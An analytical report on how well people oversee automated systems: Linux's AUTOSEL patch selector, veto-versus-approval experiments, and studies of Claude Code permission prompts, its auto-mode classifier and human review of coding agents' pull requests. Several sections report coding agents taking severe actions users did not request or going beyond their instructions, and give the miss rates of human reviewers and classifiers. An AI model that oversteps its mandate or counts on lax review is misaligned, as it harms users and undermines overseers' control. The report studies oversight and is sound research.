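The argument led to a longer objection window. Levin first offered 14 days, but a month later Biggers found that patches were still moving faster than that. On 30 March they settled on at least 14 days between the email and the release, and at least 18 days between mainline and the release.

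Levin had noted that few replies came after the first seven days. Reviewers at Apache and similar projects also raised nearly all their issues within a week. But a reviewer who knows a patch has already gone out has less reason to reply, so the small number of late replies is weak evidence that a week was enough.

Waiting longer also gives mainline users time to find faults, even if no reviewer reads the email. They had found the graphics regression almost immediately. The wait only helps if someone checks for new reports before releasing the patch. It also leaves users exposed for longer to the bugs that good patches would fix.

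### Did the machine's choices cause more regressions?

Levin defended AUTOSEL with figures from version 5.15, which he had picked arbitrarily. He counted how many of its backported patches had caused a regression that users could see.

| Patches | Total | Caused a regression | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged for the stable kernels | 3,676 | 170 | 4.6% |
| Not tagged | 10,553 | 434 | 4.1% |

The gap is small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, Biggers pointed out that the second row also includes patches that people requested later without a tag, so it does not show AUTOSEL's own rate. He expected many of those patches to be safer because they had spent a long time in mainline.

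Levin's figures are consistent with AUTOSEL's patches having either a higher or a lower regression rate than tagged patches. If AUTOSEL selected half of the untagged patches and 3% of the other half caused regressions, the rate for its patches would be 5.2%, above the rate for tagged patches. If 5% of the other half caused regressions, the rate for AUTOSEL's patches would be 3.2%, below the rate for tagged patches.

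Biggers also objected that Levin's count relied on later patches that named the one they repaired, so it could miss regressions caused by backporting only part of a series. He added that, in his experience, many of AUTOSEL's selections fixed nothing. If half of them were useless, a 4% regression rate per patch would mean 8% per actual fix. Levin asked for evidence that so many were useless, but accepted that aspects of the process skewed the numbers.

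The comparison could also favour AUTOSEL because its patches may be simpler than the ones developers tag. Developers probably tag fixes for serious bugs, and those fixes can be complicated. Levin had earlier found that changes made late in mainline's release cycle were about three times as likely to introduce a regression. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, attributed this to their complexity.

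A fair comparison would separate AUTOSEL's patches from the rest, match them with tagged patches of similar size and age, and count missing dependencies. It still wouldn't show whether reviewers were rubber-stamping patches, because Levin's figures cover only patches that were merged, and nobody in the thread said how many bad proposals reviewers had stopped.

### The 2025 rewrite

In May 2025, Levin (2025) announced a new version of AUTOSEL that uses large language models from several companies. It compares each patch with similar past patches and explains its recommendation in writing. According to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), several models vote on each patch, and the stable maintainers consider those that get enough votes.

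Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, thought the latest large batch was much worse than the one before, with "easily 50% of false positives". He called this a "very subjective feeling" and gave no count. A false positive here is a patch that doesn't belong in a stable kernel, whether or not it breaks anything.

Even a fairly accurate tool could plausibly be wrong in half of its proposals, because so few patches are suitable. Corbet reports that stable maintainers have to review about 100 patches a day, of which perhaps five or ten should go in. Suppose eight are suitable. A tool that found all eight and wrongly selected eight others would classify 92 of the 100 patches correctly, but half of its 16 proposals would be false positives. Reviewers would then have to object to half of the emails, and under a silence rule any unsuitable patch they ignored could go in.

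Another developer complained that every one of his patch series that AUTOSEL had selected was pointless. He was replying to a post by Kroah-Hartman (gregkh) on a social network for kernel developers. Kroah-Hartman offered to add the developer's files to the list that AUTOSEL ignores. That would stop the emails to this developer but would not improve the selections sent to everyone else.

Kicinski also asked Levin to include the tool's explanations in the emails, because at first only the person running it could see them. Levin agreed. This addressed part of the 2023 complaint about missing context, since reviewers could now see why the tool had selected a patch. At a talk that Corbet reported on, an audience member asked whether people might trust such output too much. Levin replied that the models can be wrong, but people often are too.

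### Longer explanations in 2026

On 20 April 2026, Levin (2026) sent out a batch of 85 patches, with explanations under a warning that they "may be completely bogus". For a patch called *net: stmmac: Fix PTP ref clock for Tegra234*, the explanation was only an error message. This suggests that nobody checked every email before it went out, though the mistake may have done no harm because the developer's own description made the bug clear.

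Another email in the batch proposed a fix of about 18 lines to the kernel's tracing system, with an explanation of well over 1,000 words. The tool had checked whether the patch belonged to a series or depended on other changes, as Biggers had wanted in 2023. It also listed reasons against backporting, including that the bug had existed for ten years without a mainstream report. The explanation first identified the patch's author correctly, but the summary named the wrong person.

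An explanation like this can save a reviewer from searching the archives. But it takes far longer to read than the patch, and a reviewer who has to check it for mistakes may save no time. The whole batch was more than a million characters long, including the code. A reviewer who receives several such emails may read only the recommendation at the end.

AUTOSEL was still running in May 2026, when Levin proposed backporting support for several newer Logitech keyboards. People still handle the later steps, and they also make mistakes. According to a comment by rolexhamster (2026) in *no codified stable release process?*, Levin said after a faulty stable release in March that the error was his and that he was still doing many of the steps by hand.

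## Do people supervise automation worse with a veto than with a required approval?

There is little evidence that people supervise automation worse with a veto than with a required approval, as long as they are watching. Only a few experiments compare the two rules directly, and most found almost no difference. But participants answered nearly every proposal before the veto period ended, so the automation seldom acted without their response.

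Other research shows that wrong advice from a machine makes people's decisions worse. It provides little evidence about vetoes, because in the best-known studies people had to give an answer whether or not they agreed with the advice.

### Drone operators who rarely let the clock run out

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared three ways of supervising simulated remotely operated vehicles during a search for targets: management by consent (the operator must approve actions), management by exception (the operator can veto them), and manual control. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues report in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016) that performance was clearly better under consent than under either alternative. Cummings and Mitchell add that consent also produced the best situation awareness, or knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

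Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues tested the two rules again and did not find this advantage (in Vincenzi, ed., 2004, *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*). In their first experiment, 16 people supervised two or four simulated drones. When a drone photographed a target, software drew red boxes around vehicles it classified as hostile. The operator had to correct any wrong boxes and then accept or reject the image. The software also proposed new routes, which the operator had to check for threats and conflicts with other drones. Under the veto rule, if the operator had not responded, the software went ahead with an image after 40 seconds or a route after 15.

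Performance differed little between the veto and required approval, and neither was consistently better. Operators spent about 12 seconds per image under both rules, less than a third of the time available. Under the veto, they could have saved work by staying silent, but they usually answered anyway, so Ruff and colleagues called their own comparison questionable.

They ran a second experiment with another 16 people, who each supervised four drones. Some missions kept the old time limits, while others allowed only 15 seconds for an image and 10 for a route. The share of images that went through because the operator had not answered in time was 1% with the long limits and 12.4% with the short ones. The choice of rule again did not significantly affect performance, except in combination with the time limit.

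When the veto had a short time limit, operators processed images faster but found the work harder. The researchers suspect that they hurried because the software might otherwise act on a mistake. The veto was supposed to reduce their workload, but with the short limit it seems to have increased it.

The harm that unanswered images could do depends on how reliable the software is. In the less reliable of its two settings, it handled 75% of images correctly. If the unanswered images were typical, about 3 in every 100 images would have gone through with an uncorrected mistake. In the more reliable setting, where the software handled 98% correctly, about 1 in 400 would have.

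### Two tests with nearly identical scores

The most precise comparison comes from a master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009). In it, 24 students used the same simulator twice, once under each rule, in random order. Eight were training as pilots, eight were training as air traffic controllers, and eight were studying human factors (how people work with machines). Each mission included 15 images, and the software marked the vehicles correctly in 80% of cases. Under the veto rule, the software acted after 15 seconds, though students could press a button to restart the clock.

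Reynolds also gives results from an earlier experiment by Wasson, who used the same missions in 2005 but gave each participant only one of the rules. In both experiments, people had to deal with a warning light and unidentified aircraft while checking the images.

| | Wasson: approval | Wasson: veto | Reynolds: approval | Reynolds: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 89% | 88% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
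| Time per image | 4.6 s | 6.0 s | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Time to deal with the warning light | 8.9 s | 11.0 s | 8.4 s | 8.1 s |
| Time to deal with an unidentified aircraft | 8.8 s | 8.0 s | 7.5 s | 6.9 s |

No difference between the rules in Reynolds's experiment was statistically significant. The students also rated their workload and their awareness of events almost the same under both rules.

The non-significant result could hide a real difference in accuracy, but that difference would have to be fairly small. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Reynolds's figures, runs from about two percentage points in favour of approval to about two in favour of the veto. However, accuracy was measured across all the images, and the software had made a mistake in only a fifth of them. If the whole difference fell on that fifth, the detection rate could be about ten percentage points lower under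 one rule than the other without the experiment showing it.

The students did well under both rules, misjudging about 4.5% of all images. Even if all those errors were on images the software had got wrong, the students still caught more than three-quarters of its mistakes.

They also had unusual reasons to pay attention. Each session was short, and the best performer won $100. Some students told Reynolds the tasks were too simple and boring, and that the prize or the competition kept them alert. Wasson's participants, who competed for $20, were slower and less accurate. Reynolds thinks the smaller prize may explain this, although the two groups also had different backgrounds.

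No student let the time limit expire more than once, and most considered the automatic option more of a nuisance than a help. In practice, they worked under required approval both times, so the matching scores are unsurprising.

People in the simulator were shown every image and had little else to do, so they noticed each proposal. The simulator therefore mainly tested whether people detect faults less well when they hold a veto, and there is no sign that they do. The customers in the audit experiments had other things to do, and most of those who had to reply only if something was wrong did not report the error.

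As a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer catches 78% of the faults in the proposals she examines, about as well as Reynolds's students did. If 12% of proposals take effect before she has looked at them, her overall detection rate falls to 69%. If 60% do, it falls to 31%, although her judgement is as good as before. Under a sign-off rule it stays at 78%, provided she examines everything she approves.

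### Eight wrong targets

One experiment does seem to link the veto to dangerous mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people with experience of drones, flying or the military, and divided them into four groups of three. Each person supervised four drones that were attacking enemy air defences. The groups had different amounts of help:

- The first group had a table of targets and times.
- The second had the same information as a coloured timeline.
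- The third had the timeline, along with warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for moving deadlines.
- The fourth had the timeline and software that armed and fired the weapons itself. An operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

The first three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves.

Each operator flew two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who overlooked the message could destroy something that was no longer a target. There were normally two chances to make this mistake in the quieter mission and three in the busier one.

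The 12 operators destroyed a total of eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier mission. The veto group destroyed more than the second and third groups. Cummings and Mitchell inferred that its members had become complacent and let the software fire without checking the updated list. They thought this might be automation bias.

The rest of their data makes this doubtful. The first group also destroyed more wrong targets than the second and third. Its members had to fire every weapon themselves, so complacency about automatic firing can't explain their errors. The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. With three people in each group and eight errors in total, one inattentive operator could have changed the ranking.

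The experiment also had no group whose software prepared to fire and then waited for approval. Cummings and Mitchell treat the third group as the nearest thing to management by consent, and it had the lowest scores in the busier mission. But its software only gave advice about the schedule. In response, the operators requested too many deadline changes, which gave them more work. They also worried as much about busy periods 10 or 15 minutes away as about those in the next five minutes, though the later ones were much less likely to happen. Their poor scores are evidence against this kind of forecast, but they provide very little evidence about asking for approval before firing.

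The veto group did seem to understand the current situation better than the others, perhaps because its members had less to do. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the veto group performed best on several measures but destroyed more friendly targets.

Cummings and Mitchell concluded that a veto might be acceptable for reconnaissance but perhaps not for firing weapons. That advice is sensible whether or not the veto caused the errors in their experiment, because a mistake in firing weapons is much worse than a mistake in reconnaissance.

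### When there is no time to wait for approval

A veto has an obvious advantage when doing nothing is dangerous. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern asked six licensed pilots to fly a simulated drone through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. A collision-avoidance system sometimes issued instructions to climb or descend. In one condition, the pilots had to enter the new altitude by hand. In another, software prepared the change and made it after five seconds unless the pilot rejected it.

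Pilots who entered the altitude by hand took almost 11 seconds on average and correctly followed 74% of the instructions. With the veto, they answered in about 3.5 seconds and correctly followed 90%. Some of this improvement must come from having the change ready to accept. A sign-off rule could offer that too, but Kenny and Fern did not test one. If a pilot hesitated, though, the drone would stay on a collision course under a sign-off rule and move out of the way under the veto rule.

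All the automatic changes in this experiment followed the instructions, so it can't show how often the pilots would have stopped a bad one. Five seconds would have given them little time to notice a mistake.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Accepting less checking makes sense for a less critical task, but it is more worrying when the workload is high, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice that the automation is about to do something wrong. More than three-quarters of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

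Choosing when to object is also difficult. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work through a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They describe a dilemma for the controller. Stepping in early is hard to justify because the problem may never develop, but waiting until it is clear may leave little time to solve it.

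This can also happen more slowly to a software maintainer who has a vague doubt about a change, because the deadline may pass before she finds the technical reason that Apache requires for a veto.

People can also miss problems when their approval is required. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents in which the automation needed their consent before it acted. The researchers built conflicts into the proposals and varied the kind of conflict, the time pressure and the display design. Pilots sometimes consented without noticing the conflict.

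### The Patriot shootings in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put such friendly-fire incidents at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war. That would be two out of 11, which fits MIT Technology Review's count of eight, possibly nine, Iraqi missiles shot down.

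A psychologist who first worked with the Patriot missile system in the 1970s describes its two modes in an account published by CNAS (2017), an American defence think tank. The crew has to approve a launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system can launch unless the crew stops it. The first mode resembles a sign-off rule, and the second resembles a silence rule with a very short objection window.

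A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2003 and 2004. MIT Technology Review quotes the task force's finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and reports that the Army had trained the operators to trust the system. This is why people often cite the shootings as a warning about vetoes.

But they are a poor test of the two rules. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile in self-defence after the system classified the plane as an incoming missile, which is closer to a mistaken approval than to a missed veto. The Tornado was also flying without a working signal to identify it as friendly. British investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise it if they had had better information about what was in the air around them.

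Training had also made the mistake harder to catch. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for the preceding 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

An operator will probably let a wrong launch go ahead under either rule if she believes the computer, can't see the wider situation and has only moments to decide. Requiring approval gives her one more chance to stop it, but no added information to show that the plane is friendly.

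### Wrong advice misleads people who have to answer

Researchers have studied automation bias much more than they have compared vetoes with approvals. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch the instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that pointed out events and told them what to do. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the instruments were always right.

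The study distinguished two kinds of error. An error of omission happens when a person misses something because the computer did not flag it. When the computer did not flag an event, students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Students who relied on the computer did so about 65% of the time.

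A coding agent could cause both kinds. If its description of the upload fix leaves out the missing file-size check, a maintainer who reads only the description will miss the problem. If the description includes a false claim that another part of the program now limits file sizes, she may believe it and not check.

Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

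Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with wrong advice was about twice as large.

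The radiologists and the doctors all had to give an answer, as a reviewer does when approval is required, and wrong advice still misled many of them. This is good evidence that required approval does not prevent automation bias. Because nobody in either study could let the advice take effect by saying nothing, the results provide no evidence about whether a veto makes the bias worse.

Reynolds's students resisted wrong suggestions much better than the radiologists did, most likely because they had an easier task. In most of the images, they could tell a threat from a harmless vehicle at a glance by its colour, so checking the software took hardly any effort. Mammograms are much harder to judge, and so are changes to unfamiliar code. The difficulty of checking may well affect the detection rate more than the choice between a veto and an approval.

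### What expertise, accountability and time pressure change

Expertise helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In Reynolds's experiment, expertise made no clear difference. Student pilots judged 97.5% of images correctly, student controllers 91% and students with neither kind of training 98%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Flight training was little help in spotting coloured vehicles. Expertise probably helps only when it gives reviewers a way to check the machine's answer.

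The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not reduce errors. In a similar experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt more accountable did make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people.

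This could give required approval an advantage that the drone simulators could not show. The project can later ask the person named on an approval why she let a fault through, but it has no particular person to ask when a change went in because nobody on a mailing list objected. A silence rule could remove much of this difference by naming a responsible reviewer for each change.

Time pressure seems to make supervision worse under any rule. Seven of the eight wrong targets in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from the busier mission, including those in groups that had no veto. In Ruff and colleagues' first experiment, people supervising four drones took longer over each image than people supervising two. With a veto, the machine also acts when time runs out. The share of images that went through unanswered rose from 1% to 12.4% when the limit fell from 40 seconds to 15.

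A longer window would not necessarily bring that share back down. In the simulators, the proposal stayed on the operator's screen until the deadline. A maintainer who has three days can put a change aside and forget about it. To test the veto under those conditions, researchers would have to plant faults in real proposals, assign one of the two rules at random, and let reviewers fit the checking around their other work for several weeks. The audit experiments did roughly this with letters about bank and shop accounts, but none of the automation experiments described here did.

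## Does requiring explicit approval keep people attentive to AI-written code?

Requiring explicit approval doesn't keep people attentive on its own. In an experiment with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command that a coding agent seemed to be asking to run. The evidence from pull requests is harder to interpret, because a recorded approval doesn't show what the reviewer looked at. At one company, it also didn't show whether a person had made the decision.

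### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Each prompt is a small sign-off rule, since the agent waits until the user approves or refuses.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that works like the planted errors in the audit studies. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, which ran in a test environment, one approval prompt's text changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

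Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the commands past an automated classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published figures imply this overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

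Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Whether this was rubber-stamping depends on how often the testers refused safe commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, early in a session they approved 83% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones. After 50 prompts, they approved 95% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones, which is rubber-stamping.

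### How far the experiment carries

Real users might do better than the testers because they would be protecting their own files, while the testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment mattered. But real users might also do worse, because the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An agent's real mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branch of a project after a vague request to tidy up, are often harder to recognise.

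Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the classifier.

The experiment had no group in which the command would go ahead unless the tester objected in time, so it can't show whether a silence rule would have lowered the detection rate. The rate under required approval was 13.6%, so a silence rule could have lowered it by at most 13.6 percentage points.

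Of the clothing shop's customers who got a positive request with a wrong balance, 31% signed for it, while 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command. One likely reason for this difference is that a customer could ignore the letter, whereas a permission prompt stops the work until somebody answers it. Approving is the quickest way to resume work, and refusing may mean waiting while the agent looks for another method.

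### Why people approve prompts but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the whole-task plans that the agent asks them to approve. Anthropic thinks this suggests that people scrutinise plans more closely and that many approve permission prompts by reflex.

Plans may also deserve rejection more often than prompts do. Most prompts are for something routine, such as running a test, so bad proposals are rare and we can learn almost nothing about users' attention from a high approval rate. A plan can be unsatisfactory for many reasons unrelated to safety. A user may reject it because it leaves out a feature, or because reading it made her realise that she wanted something else.

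Both explanations are probably partly true. The experiment supports the first, at least for the testers, because it fixed the number of dangerous commands in advance. Nobody has done the same with plans. To find out whether people read plans more carefully, researchers would have to plant comparable faults in plans and in prompts and see which ones users caught.

People who have to approve everything also look for ways to stop being asked, and the usage data gives better evidence of this problem. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off altogether. An approval requirement that users can turn off may therefore mainly protect people who were already careful.

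### From asking permission to automatic checks

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier rather than the user decides whether a risky action goes ahead. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps in an earlier version:

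1. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. The classifier examines everything else, including most commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.
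4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and hands control back to the user.

A user who is watching can still interrupt the agent, but the agent doesn't announce each action and wait for an objection, as the silence rule defined earlier requires. This is closer to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts and then informs the person.

Users who see fewer prompts may pay more attention to each one. In the earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Suppose it blocks 0.4% of safe commands and 89% of dangerous ones, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who reviewed only the blocked commands would then find that about 18% were dangerous. People searching for rare targets miss fewer of them when the targets are more common, so reviewing only blocked commands should help, though Anthropic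 hasn't tested this.

The classifier does worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. People do catch some of these mistakes, since some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

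Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model did the grading.

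### How many of agents' pull requests does a person review?

A permission prompt usually concerns a single action and appears in the middle of other work. A pull request is a finished change that a reviewer can open when she has time, so we might expect her to look harder at it. Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) reports that the dataset contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 code repositories, along with a smaller selection of 33,596 from 2,807 repositories.

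In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined that selection, which is limited to fairly popular repositories. They also compared pull requests from agents and from people in the repositories that had both.

| | Agents, all selected repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
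| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The first column shows that no person visibly took part in reviewing 84% of the agents' pull requests. Much of that figure is due to where people use agents rather than how they treat agents' code. In the shared repositories, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. In the remaining repositories, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' pull requests.

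A developer working alone in a personal repository has nobody else to ask for a review. She may instruct an agent, read the result on her own screen and merge it without leaving a comment. AIDev's selection of popular repositories excludes many such projects, but a popular project can also have a single maintainer. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 78% of agents' merged pull requests and 58% of people's.

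*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 40% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. She didn't write the code, so she can look at it fresh, but she asked for it and probably wants it to work.

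The definition of a review matters just as much. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody had commented, even if somebody had silently approved it, and they included pull requests that were never merged. By their count, 69% of people's pull requests in the shared repositories had no human reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports about 14% for people's merged pull requests.

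The same study found that review of agents' code has increased. More than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the figure for people's code. This is the best evidence that projects don't simply get used to merging agents' work unread. It also means Duma and colleagues' 61%, which comes from older data, is probably out of date.

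### What the reviewers did

Human comments on agents' pull requests are often instructions. In the full selection, Duma and colleagues classed 28% of them as attempts to steer an AI agent, for example by telling it to fix a failed test, and 7% as commands to other software. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). On people's pull requests in the shared repositories, only 2% of human comments were instructions to an agent. This difference is not evidence of inattention, because a reviewer can read the code carefully before giving an instruction.

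Few reviews visibly changed the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests from a set they had tried to limit to human-reviewed work. In 79%, they found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made revisions. Reviewers had done so in 15%, and the rest were unclear. Reviewers had helped shape 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Codex may have had simpler tasks, or more of its users may have revised the work before submitting it.

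Rejections are no better as a measure of attention. Of 353 rejected pull requests, only 36% had clearly failed for technical reasons. Another 31% were duplicates, abandoned, or unsuitable for other reasons unrelated to the code's quality, and the remaining third had no visible explanation.

Reviewers seem to take more care when they can see that a change is risky. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by AI agents. Projects took longer to review these than agents' other pull requests and merged a smaller share of them. However, rejection was linked more strongly to complexity and verbosity than to explicit security topics. The upload fix that removed the file-size check might not have received extra care, because its description made it look like an ordinary bug fix.

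### Do reviewers relax with experience?

Individual reviewers approve more of agents' work as they gain experience with it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, people left 22% fewer comments on specific lines and requested changes half as often.

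There are at least three possible explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' code: reviewers may have stopped looking carefully, had too much work, or learned that the code was usually sound. Yu and colleagues favour a mixture of the first two, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. But reviewers who had correctly learned to trust the agents would also comment less. The agents improved during 2025, and frequent users may learn to give them better instructions. Approvals of people's code fell in the same projects over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

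A follow-up on the same reviewers gives some reason to doubt that they had stopped thinking. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but found no significant decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. Experienced reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before.

Neither study measured code quality, so neither can give a detection rate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) comes a little closer by tracking later repairs to 6,774 merged pull requests by agents. Their odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times those of people's merged pull requests in the same repositories. At the time of merging, the pull requests that would later need a fix looked almost the same as the others, so an attentive reviewer would have had little basis for deciding which changes to examine more closely.

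Some faults may be easy to miss because they break nothing. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely new code in one busy repository resembled functions the project already had. The average similarity score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something they could have reused. Duplicated code works at first, but a developer who later fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other.

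The researchers also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments across a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' code were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites this as a sign that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, which goes further than the evidence. The software was trained on general English, and people may see no point in being angry with a program. The researchers also didn't check whether the reviewers of duplicated code wrote the friendlier comments.

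### What reviewers say they do

Most reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than those written by people, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for one written by a person.

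Rahman, Alam and colleagues reported in a second paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), that reviewers didn't reject changes just because AI had written them. They were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, if somebody had checked it beyond running the automated tests, and if a person would answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards. Otherwise, they might put it off or reject it, because the work of understanding it would fall on them.

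These statements are about what people would do. In the pull requests that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers became more willing to approve agents' work as they saw more of it. Both findings can be true, since a reviewer can start out suspicious and relax later, or hold a strict standard but apply it only when she has time.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that knowing AI wrote the code doesn't make reviewers more careful. In a study by Singh and others, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Telling them whether a person or an AI had written it made no clear difference. But they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which fits the finding from the automation experiments that people follow wrong advice more often when it is hard to check.

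### When an agent gives the approval

All of this assumes that an approval under a person's name came from that person. A merge record can also name a machine when a person made the decision. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found 54 pull requests from agents that an automated account had merged. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review first and the software only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, though someone may have set the project to merge automatically once the tests passed. On this evidence, automatic merging with no human decision was rare in the projects they studied.

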